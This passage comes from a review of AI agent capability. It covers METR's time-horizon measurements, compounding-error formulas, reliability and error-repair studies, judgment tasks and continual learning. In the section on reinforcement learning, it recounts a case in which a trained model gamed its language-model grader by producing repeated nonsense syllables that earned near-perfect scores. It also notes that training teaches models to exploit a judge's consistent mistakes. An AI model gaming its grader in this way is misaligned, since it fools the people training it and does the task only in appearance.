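An interval from 5 to 66 hours is too wide to be of much use. It is this wide because researchers need plenty of tasks on both sides of the point where an agent succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the long tasks at least sometimes, so very few remained to show where it stops succeeding.

Most of the human times for long tasks are also educated guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January collection that last eight hours or more. Across all 228 tasks, Fithian finds that experts estimated the length of 29 per cent. Better data would be expensive because one attempt at a 40-hour task takes a professional a week, METR likes to have several attempts, and many of them fail.

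Defenders of the chart reply that its slope is more trustworthy than any point on it. If METR chose unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon would come out too short, but the rate of growth would hardly change. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time hardly changed. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widened the intervals around individual horizons by only 14 per cent. No one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

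*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way around the shortage of human timings. It uses many models' results to place tasks on a difficulty scale, matches that scale to the available human times, and predicts human times for tasks that no person has done. This is far cheaper than hiring people to do them. But a horizon built on these predictions would partly measure models against other models, whereas METR's method has the advantage of measuring them against people.

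Fithian and Nguyen point out that difficulty rises fairly regularly with the time people need across the tasks METR has tested, which reach about 30 hours. For longer tasks, difficulty might level off or rise more steeply. The new collection includes longer tasks, but the conclusions it can support will depend on how well METR could estimate the length of tasks that few people have completed.

### Tidy tasks

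All of METR's earlier tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can score, which real work rarely has. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real work often involves other people, limited resources, changing conditions and serious consequences for failure. To see how much this matters, they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their results improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau on either.

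The researchers also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and found a doubling time of only about 70 days. The growth looks this fast partly because the benchmark's estimates of human completion times were too short for the easiest problems, which made weaker models look worse than they were.

These checks suggest that results on tidy tasks overstate agents' current abilities more than their rate of improvement. The checks aren't conclusive, because METR scored even its messiest task automatically. In later work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running tests on it. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

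The measure may not work at all in some fields, because a horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Human time is a good predictor of difficulty for AI on METR's software tasks, but METR found a low correlation between the two for video understanding. Fithian and Nguyen cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of office and other economic tasks.

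The gap between test and workplace performance could be large even in research and software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

For METR's tasks, doublings in length don't all represent the same amount of progress, though they can seem to because the chart's vertical scale gives each one the same height. Fithian and Nguyen found in October 2026 that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes.

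METR assumes a straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. The researchers replaced that line with a flexible curve, fitted it to some of the task families, and used it to predict results on the rest. The curve outperformed a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, though mostly because of models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original margin of error. The horizons of the strongest models barely changed, so the correction mainly affects the earlier part of the chart.

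Fithian and Nguyen's other result is more favourable to METR. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The chart evidently tracks real differences in ability at software work, even where it is doubtful that the minutes mean what they appear to mean. Fithian and Nguyen also do not dispute the exponential growth. METR does not use a model's release date to calculate its horizon, so the method cannot have built in the trend.

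Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further. He argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always means the same increase in capability, the way one degree Celsius always means the same increase in heat. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, has suddenly jumped or has stalled all require such a unit. If he is right, a break in trend on METR's chart or Epoch AI's index might be smooth on another equally reasonable scale.

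This is a serious problem when the horizon is used to measure how much more capable one model is than another, but it matters less when deciding what to delegate. A manager can make use of the fact that agents now complete many tasks that would take a newcomer a week, without knowing whether the step from a day to a week was larger than the step from an hour to a day.

### Projects longer than a week

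Length may stop being a good measure of a task's difficulty at around a working week. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Nobody would split the debugging of one failed test among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, can be divided, but the parts keep affecting each other. A month-long software project usually benefits from a written design and separate pieces, and a project of several years always has them. Few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as fixing a bug, though a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture might be.

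If that is right, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage and divide up the work, others would do it, and written records would hold what no single agent could remember. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People working on a project share an understanding of the whole that they never write down, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can keep far more detailed records than any human team would tolerate. By March 2026 they had already built a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Either would take a person weeks or months, although both had unusually precise specifications. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring such projects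 by how long they would take a large team, since a team can also work in parallel on the parts that can be divided.

If task length stopped limiting agents past a certain point, an ordinary increase in capability could cause a sudden change in their effects. But Cotra's condition is that agents do 80-hour tasks consistently, and agents with a 50 per cent horizon of 80 hours would fail about half of them. If success declined with task length as gradually as it does for GPT-5, even an 80 per cent success rate on 80-hour tasks would require a 50 per cent horizon of about 440 hours. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, agents would take about another year to reach that horizon.

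## Why errors add up over long tasks

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake that ruins it. In the simplest model of this, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and can never repair a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times:

success = p^n.

With 99 per cent accuracy, the agent completes 10 steps about 90 per cent of the time, 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. Solving for n gives the number of steps it can complete at a chosen success rate s:

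n = ln s / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. Because no model is perfect, every agent will almost certainly fail if the task is long enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued from similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same formula can be good news. When p is close to 1, an agent has even odds of success on a task of about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can do. A rise in p from 99 to 99.5 per cent would barely show on a benchmark of short questions,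 but it would let the agent do tasks twice as long.

### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's time-horizon data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance:

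success = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 per cent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

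On this model, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 59 minutes at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. That is a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He calculated that, if horizons double every seven months, agents would complete tasks of any given length with 99 per cent success about four years after doing so with 50 per cent success. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

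A constant failure rate would also suggest that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes. People seem to do better on long tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and on more than 20 per cent of those lasting 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict 6 per cent. People may be better at repairing mistakes, or the data may mix stronger and weaker workers.

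Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that a more flexible curve had changed his mind:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the overall length of task an agent can manage, and k describes how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 99 per cent horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50 per cent horizon, compared with 1/70 if the rate is constant, so high reliability looks further away. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long as this curve does. Ord concludes that horizons at 99 per cent are "deeply uncertain".

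*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't even establish whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task. Suppose an agent has 99.9 per cent accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 95 per cent on the other half, and that neither figure changes. It will complete 51 per cent of 50-step tasks and 46 per cent of 100-step tasks. The failure rate looks much lower over the second fifty steps than over the first fifty, but only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by then. For most models on METR's revised tasks, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises, falls or stays constant within each task.

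Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these cases, but only if the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the shared steps in the longer chain. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. These were arithmetic exercises, not agent tasks, but they show that a step can become harder simply because it belongs to a longer task, which p^n does not account for.

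Zhao also reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no sign that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. For several of the leading models, the rate appeared to rise, but that conclusion depends on an assumption that did not hold in the arithmetic experiments.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they carry out good plans badly, so they gave the models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt listed 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

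In the first experiment, nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they made mistakes when they had to combine the two while keeping track of the total. Larger models lasted many more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge, so size seems to improve reliability as well as knowledge.

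Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. With more errors in the history, it fell further. They call this second effect "self-conditioning". A model trained to predict likely text may continue a series of wrong answers with another. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length, but their own earlier mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

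Making models larger did not stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely, but letting them reason did. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model to get the right answer instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Another is that the set-up deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so it started each turn fresh.

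The researchers then tested how many numbers the leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies 99.99 per cent accuracy per step and Gemini's 99.81 per cent, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

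### Two studies of reliability

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured the decline across 10,664 runs by nine models. Six were open models with between 1.2 and 671 billion parameters, and three were older commercial ones, such as GPT-4o-mini. The four tasks were updating account balances, tracking a variable, editing a short piece of text, and following a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16.

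A curve of the form p^n fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but p, the accuracy per step, was not really constant. On average it fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agents rarely recovered. Earlier errors may explain some of the fall in accuracy, because one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong even if the agent does the remaining sums correctly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately from the total it started with.

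Accuracy per step rose only weakly with model size, with a correlation of +0.36 across the six open models, which are too few for a precise figure. None of the nine models is from the generation of reasoning models that agents used in 2026. Mittal's projections for longer work are also doubtful. With an average accuracy of 0.61, the formula gives 2 per cent success over eight steps (0.61^8), but Mittal reports 42 per cent. The measured decline within runs doesn't depend on those projections.

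Mittal also found that giving the models a shortened history made them deteriorate faster. Sinha and colleagues had found the opposite when they deleted all but the most recent turns. In Sinha's task, a model needs only the latest total, whereas Mittal suspects the shortened histories left out reasoning the models still needed. Trimming the history is risky when nobody knows which details will matter later.

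Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran a broader test, with 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Ten models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. The researchers used four measures of reliability:

- the reliability decay curve, which tracks success as tasks get longer;
- the graceful degradation score, which gives partial credit for completed subtasks;
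- the variance amplification factor, which compares how much results vary on long and short tasks;
- the meltdown onset point, the step at which an agent begins switching between tools without any clear pattern.

The average success rate was 76.3 per cent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1 per cent on tasks that take two hours or more. The partial-credit scores show that the decline depended heavily on the type of work.

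| Type of task | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Document work that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming of the same length. The compounding model depends on the number of steps, so it predicts different success rates for the two kinds of work, while a half-life measured in human minutes would predict the same rate for both.

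Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than p^n because one error makes others more likely. The evidence for this is weak. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they used p^n to predict 33 per cent success on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, assuming these were four times as long as the shortest tasks. The model's actual success rate was 22 per cent. But under the paper's categories, those tasks were at least six times as long. At six times, the prediction would be 19 per cent, which is lower than the actual rate. Average success was also slightly higher on the longest tasks than on the next longest.

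The best models scored highest on the other two measures, variance amplification and meltdown rate. Their high variance amplification mostly follows from their success rates, because a model that nearly always succeeds on short tasks and usually succeeds on long ones will have more varied results on the long ones. DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19 per cent of its runs on the longest tasks, perhaps because it tried more ambitious strategies. The meltdown measure is based on disorderly use of many tools, so it would miss an agent that repeats a single call forever.

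The second scaffold added a simple memory of notes that the agent could write and then saw at every turn. On tasks longer than half an hour, this lowered the partial-credit scores of six models, made little difference to four and helped none. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers explain that writing and rereading notes used up limited steps and space in the context window. More selective memory may work better. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents repaired a mistake and stored the lesson. When they met the same task again, 77 per cent of the repairs still worked, compared with 52 per cent for an agent that simply tried again.

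Khanal and colleagues tested only open models and expect the leading commercial ones to be more reliable. Even so, the three best open models completed about 80 per cent of the tasks longer than two hours.

### How checking and repair change the formula

The simple model treats every mistake as fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a fraction c of its mistakes before they do any harm. Only the remaining mistakes count, so the formula becomes

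success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never repairs its mistakes has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it has the same chance on a 138-step task, and if it repairs nine in ten, on a 693-step task. Repairing nine in ten mistakes therefore has the same effect as raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

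Checks can also introduce errors. If a check spoils a fraction f of correct steps, the error rate per step becomes (1 − p)(1 − c) + pf. With 99 per cent accuracy, a check that repairs 90 per cent of mistakes but spoils 1 per cent of correct steps raises the error rate from 1 per cent to 1.09 per cent. This may be one reason self-checking often disappoints. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify each total, some used up their context windows sooner, and the reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback.

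Agents that can see the results of their actions recover from many errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop software. Two language models proposed where errors had occurred, and three researchers checked every proposal. The agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors (52 per cent) without help, often within a few steps. In one case, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

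If half of all errors are harmless, an agent can do tasks about twice as long as the simple formula predicts. Mittal's agents seldom recovered from errors, but most were older models, and a wrong account balance is harder to notice than the wrong web page. An agent that recovers from an error may still fail to finish the task.

Developers can train models to recover from errors. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model better at continuing correctly after an intermediate error. This fits METR's earlier observation that the reasoning model o1 repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4 did.

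Checking can also happen outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the vote is correct is

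1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With 99 per cent accuracy and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance is about 34 per cent, and with a lead of four it is about 99 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes. The actual model was more than 99 per cent accurate on most moves. The system used a lead of three, discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and completed the puzzle without an error.

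The puzzle suits this method unusually well. It came already divided into tiny steps, with the strategy supplied, and each move had one right answer. Different samples also rarely made the same mistake. In a test of 10,000 positions, no move was wrong in two separate runs. Sinha and colleagues found that voting brought only marginal gains on their running-total task, and voting can't fix a misunderstanding that every sample shares.

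A less demanding approach is to restart from a checked result. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to that of a short task. In practice, someone still has to obtain the correct value.

### Is compounding error a barrier to scaling?

People finish projects that take years, even though they make mistakes, because they check and repair their work. The pessimists are right that p^n approaches zero for any p below 1, but this applies to people too. Real tasks also have a finite length, so agents can become useful without an error rate of zero or an unlimited horizon. The speed at which the error rate falls matters more. In Ord's original model, if the horizon doubles every seven months, the failure rate halves every seven months.

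A better argument for a barrier is that mistakes become more frequent during a run and that bigger models do not fix this. Sinha and colleagues found this in models that answer without thinking, and Mittal's weak correlation with size is consistent with it. However, reasoning models did not become less accurate after their own mistakes. If scaling includes reinforcement learning and longer thinking as well as larger pretraining runs, it has already removed one of the main causes of compounding error.

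Small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete, as the optimists argue, but those gains may be expensive. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, means eliminating nine out of ten mistakes. Sinha and colleagues calculated how much a lower error rate extends task length, but not how much it costs to achieve. If each halving of the error rate took ten times as much computation, each doubling of task length would too, and developers would soon run out of money.

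How optimistic to be also depends on what kind of mistakes remain. The formula describes random mistakes, but repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. This suggests that many failures come from something the model doesn't know or has misunderstood. Higher accuracy on routine steps won't help an agent that has misunderstood its task.

Overall, the evidence is against a fixed barrier and supports the view that scaling helps more than short benchmarks suggest. It also gives some support to the agents-first view, because scaffolds such as votes and outside checks can lengthen the tasks an agent completes without any change to its model. How much they help depends on how easy mistakes are to recognise. In the Fermat project, Lean rejected every faulty proof, so errors slowed the work but did not spoil the result. In work where only an experienced person would notice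 a mistake, an agent can keep building on it until that person looks.

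## Judgment and learning on the job

People who doubt that scaling alone will produce autonomous agents often say that language models lack judgment and continual learning. Judgment is the ability to choose well when feedback is slow or unclear. A researcher needs it to decide whether a question is worth a year's work, because no program can check that decision the way the proof checker Lean can reject a faulty proof. Continual learning means getting lastingly better at a job by doing it.

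### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable work

A verifiable task has a result that software can check quickly, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. In a judgment task, it takes an experienced person or a long wait to tell whether the result is good. Much work involves both. For example, software can check whether the figures in a report add up, but not whether the report answers the question the manager should have asked.

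Reinforcement learning requires a great many attempts and a score for each one. When the Shanghai team trained Agents-A1 to search the web, another model scored the 256 attempts in each round. If an expert had spent an hour scoring each attempt, one round would have taken more than six working weeks. If the score had depended on how a research project turned out six months later, the team could have completed two rounds a year.

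Expert scores are also noisy. Suppose a judge picks the better of two attempts with probability q. Right and wrong verdicts partly cancel out, so the number of verdicts needed before the better attempt stands out grows roughly as

1 / (2q − 1)².

This comes to 1 for a perfect judge, 25 for one that is right 60 per cent of the time, and 100 for one that is right 55 per cent of the time. Developers can collect more verdicts, but that helps only if the errors are random. If a judge makes the same mistake every time, training teaches the model to exploit it.

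Andrej Karpathy described such a case in October 2025, in an interview with Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. A language model was grading another model's solutions to mathematics problems during training, and the scores suddenly became almost perfect. The model being trained was giving answers that trailed off into a repeated nonsense syllable, and the judge was giving them full marks. Karpathy also compared learning from a single score at the end of a long attempt to sucking supervision through a straw. After solving a problem, a person reviews the work and separates the useful steps from the lucky ones, and he thought models had no real equivalent.

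### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 time-horizon update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers judgment tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation takes judgment because a design can look sensible and still be useless. A good evaluation measures something that matters, separates strong models from weak ones and is hard to cheat on, but its designer may not know whether it does all this until several models have attempted it. METR could use help designing evaluations. In June, it could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 because it did not have enough hard tasks ready (METR, 2026).

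Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing them, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if METR's bar is lower than outright usefulness, or if the staff did not count a borderline design as useful. Either way, the best designs are now close to the standard, but none is clearly good enough to use.

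The models improved over the year, but these labels can't show a rate of progress to compare with the doubling of time horizons. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The models performed worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. METR probably used the same material as in September, when one of its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 was a collection of rated arguments (METR, 2026). That collection, from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper and colleagues, 2026), contains 287 positions and 763 human-written critiques of them.

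*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used the collection to test other models, explains the scoring. A human rater has given each critique seven marks between 0 and 1, for overall quality, centrality, strength, correctness, clarity, dead weight and whether it keeps to a single issue. The model reads the position, the critique and the marking guide, and gives its own seven marks. Its error on a reasonably clear critique is

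0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|,

where Δ is the difference between the model's mark and the human rater's. If the human rater gave a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only the overall and clarity marks count, half each.

For example, suppose the human rater gives a critique 0.8 overall, 0.9 for centrality and 0.8 for strength. The model's marks are the same except for 0.6 overall and 0.5 for strength. Its error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.45), or about 0.15. Multiplying centrality by strength means a powerful objection to a side issue earns little credit.

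The model is scored against a person's opinions, so it would lose marks for being right where that person was wrong. A fair comparison with people would require others to rate the same critiques, and they would disagree with the reference ratings too. A small shortfall in the model's score might therefore reflect a difference in taste as much as a lack of judgment.

### Where models already choose well

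Other tests give a mixed picture of models' judgment. In its June evaluation, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also thought the later Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though with some uncertainty.

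Models do much better at choosing experiments. TasteVal, the test of research taste, has the same coding agent carry out every proposal, so being a better programmer gives a system no advantage. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026) reports that across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with less than half the experimental resources.

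So the model whose evaluation designs are borderline at best already chooses experiments more efficiently than experts do. The difference is probably due to feedback. An experiment in TasteVal produces a measurable result, and a developer could train a model on thousands of them, but it takes much longer to find out whether an evaluation was worth building. If so, models are weak where results are slow to arrive or hard to score, rather than at every task that calls for taste.

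### Does judgment need a new method?

One argument is that more computation lets a model make more attempts but does not identify the good ones. Without a reliable, easy-to-obtain score to use as a reward, a bigger training run would therefore produce more unscored work. METR's November results are consistent with this argument and with Epoch AI's earlier caution about its own finding of a speed-up.

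The reply is that developers can make judgment checkable by paying experts for their verdicts. Once an expert has rated an argument, software can instantly compare a model's rating with the expert's. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning, a brief period of further training on examples, made a model better at evaluating arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory. The gain persisted when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so the model had not merely learned to recognise a style. The researchers hope to use such judges to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

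However, most of the improvement was in recognising low-quality critiques, many of which other models had written. A judge that mainly catches bad arguments is less useful for training a model that seldom makes them. A judge trained on human ratings also has no obvious way to become better than its raters, whereas a model trained on programming tests can become a better programmer than any of the people who wrote the tests.

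Models got better at designing evaluations within a year, which supports the view that they are acquiring judgment gradually. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Skill at checkable work may carry over to other work, as the models-first view implies, or the laboratories may have trained their models directly on similar tasks. The answer matters a great deal because carry-over would take almost no extra work, while direct training would require new expert ratings for each kind of work.

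### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more radical solution in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a model trained on human data can learn little that people don't already know, and that the best of this data is running out. They think future agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, which started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by practising against a proof checker.

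Their agents would differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They would live in a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of a series of short conversations.
- They would act on the world and observe it directly, through software, sensors or machines, as well as through text.
- Their rewards would come from measured effects, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air, instead of from a person's opinion of a proposed action.
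- They would plan and reason about those effects, possibly in ways that don't resemble human thought.

A rater can reward only ideas that already look good to people, so an expert might give a low mark to an unfamiliar research idea that would work. Rewarding agents for measured effects addresses this problem. Silver and Sutton would let the user choose what to measure. For someone who wants to get fitter, an agent might track heart rate, sleep and steps, and it would change the mix of measurements if the user became unhappy with the results.

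The proposal works less well where good measurements don't exist. A company can count its sales, but the next quarter's sales are little evidence of whether a merger was wise. An agent that maximises a poor measurement could also do harm, much as Karpathy's model learned to produce nonsense that earned high marks. User feedback would catch some of these problems, but it relies again on human judgment, which is slow and fallible.

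Silver and Sutton's essay doesn't fit neatly into either the agents-first or the models-first view. They want agents to learn from long interaction with the world, which goes well beyond adding a scaffold to a finished model. But reinforcement learning, which they helped develop, is one of the methods laboratories are scaling up. The largest change they propose is learning from a continuous stream of experience, since today's models normally stop learning when their training ends.

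### Why models do not learn a job like employees

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He disputes the idea that companies would already be transforming their work with language models if their managers were less conservative. He argues that it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of the models, based on his experience of spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to share.

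These are short, self-contained, language-only tasks, and Patel scored the models five out of ten on them. His main complaint was that they didn't improve. As Interconnects quotes him, "You're stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". A new employee might also start at five out of ten, but would notice what the boss changes, ask why, and be much more useful six months later.

Patel compares teaching a model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child blows into the instrument, hears how it sounds and adjusts. If each student got only one try, the teacher would send the student away after the first mistake and write instructions for the next, who would read them and have to play from scratch. No set of instructions would ever be good enough. Patel thinks people who keep rewriting a model's prompt are teaching this way.

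He concedes that models learn within a session. When he co-writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs and then improve as it sees his corrections. But what it learned disappears when the session ends.

When METR compared contractors with the people who maintain its software, the maintainers were much faster. Some of that difference may come from skill, but much of it must come from knowing the project. An agent that starts every day knowing as little about the project as a contractor would keep being slowed by this, though it reads faster than a person does.

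Karpathy made a similar point when he spoke of a "decade of agents" in his 2025 interview. He compared an agent to an employee or intern, and said nobody was yet giving Claude or Codex an intern's work because the models weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix, but considered them "tractable".

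Karpathy also suggested that the missing step might be something like sleep. A person builds up memories of recent events during the day, somewhat as a model fills its context window, and the brain seems to distil some of them into lasting knowledge during sleep. A language model has no such process, and begins each session with the same weights as the last.

### Four ways to remember

Developers can give an agent some form of memory without changing its weights.

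| Method | What the agent keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full text of its recent work | Space is limited, and accuracy can fall as the text grows |
| Notes | Whatever it or a person chose to write down | Anything left out is lost, and reading notes uses up space |
| Retrieval | A large store of records, which it searches when needed | It has to know what to look for |
| Changed weights | New skills and knowledge in the network itself | Training is costly and can damage other skills |

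The first three methods change the text the network receives, not the network itself. So a person can read the notes, correct a false one and delete anything confidential. The company that runs the model can also serve many customers with the same weights.

Changing a model's weights could teach it skills that nobody can put into words, such as an editor's sense of rhythm. But training a network on something new can overwrite what it already knew, which researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". Something like this happened to Agents-A1, which did worse on a hard general exam after its first stage of training. A company would also need to stop a shared model from revealing one customer's secrets to another, and might have to repeat its safety tests after every update.

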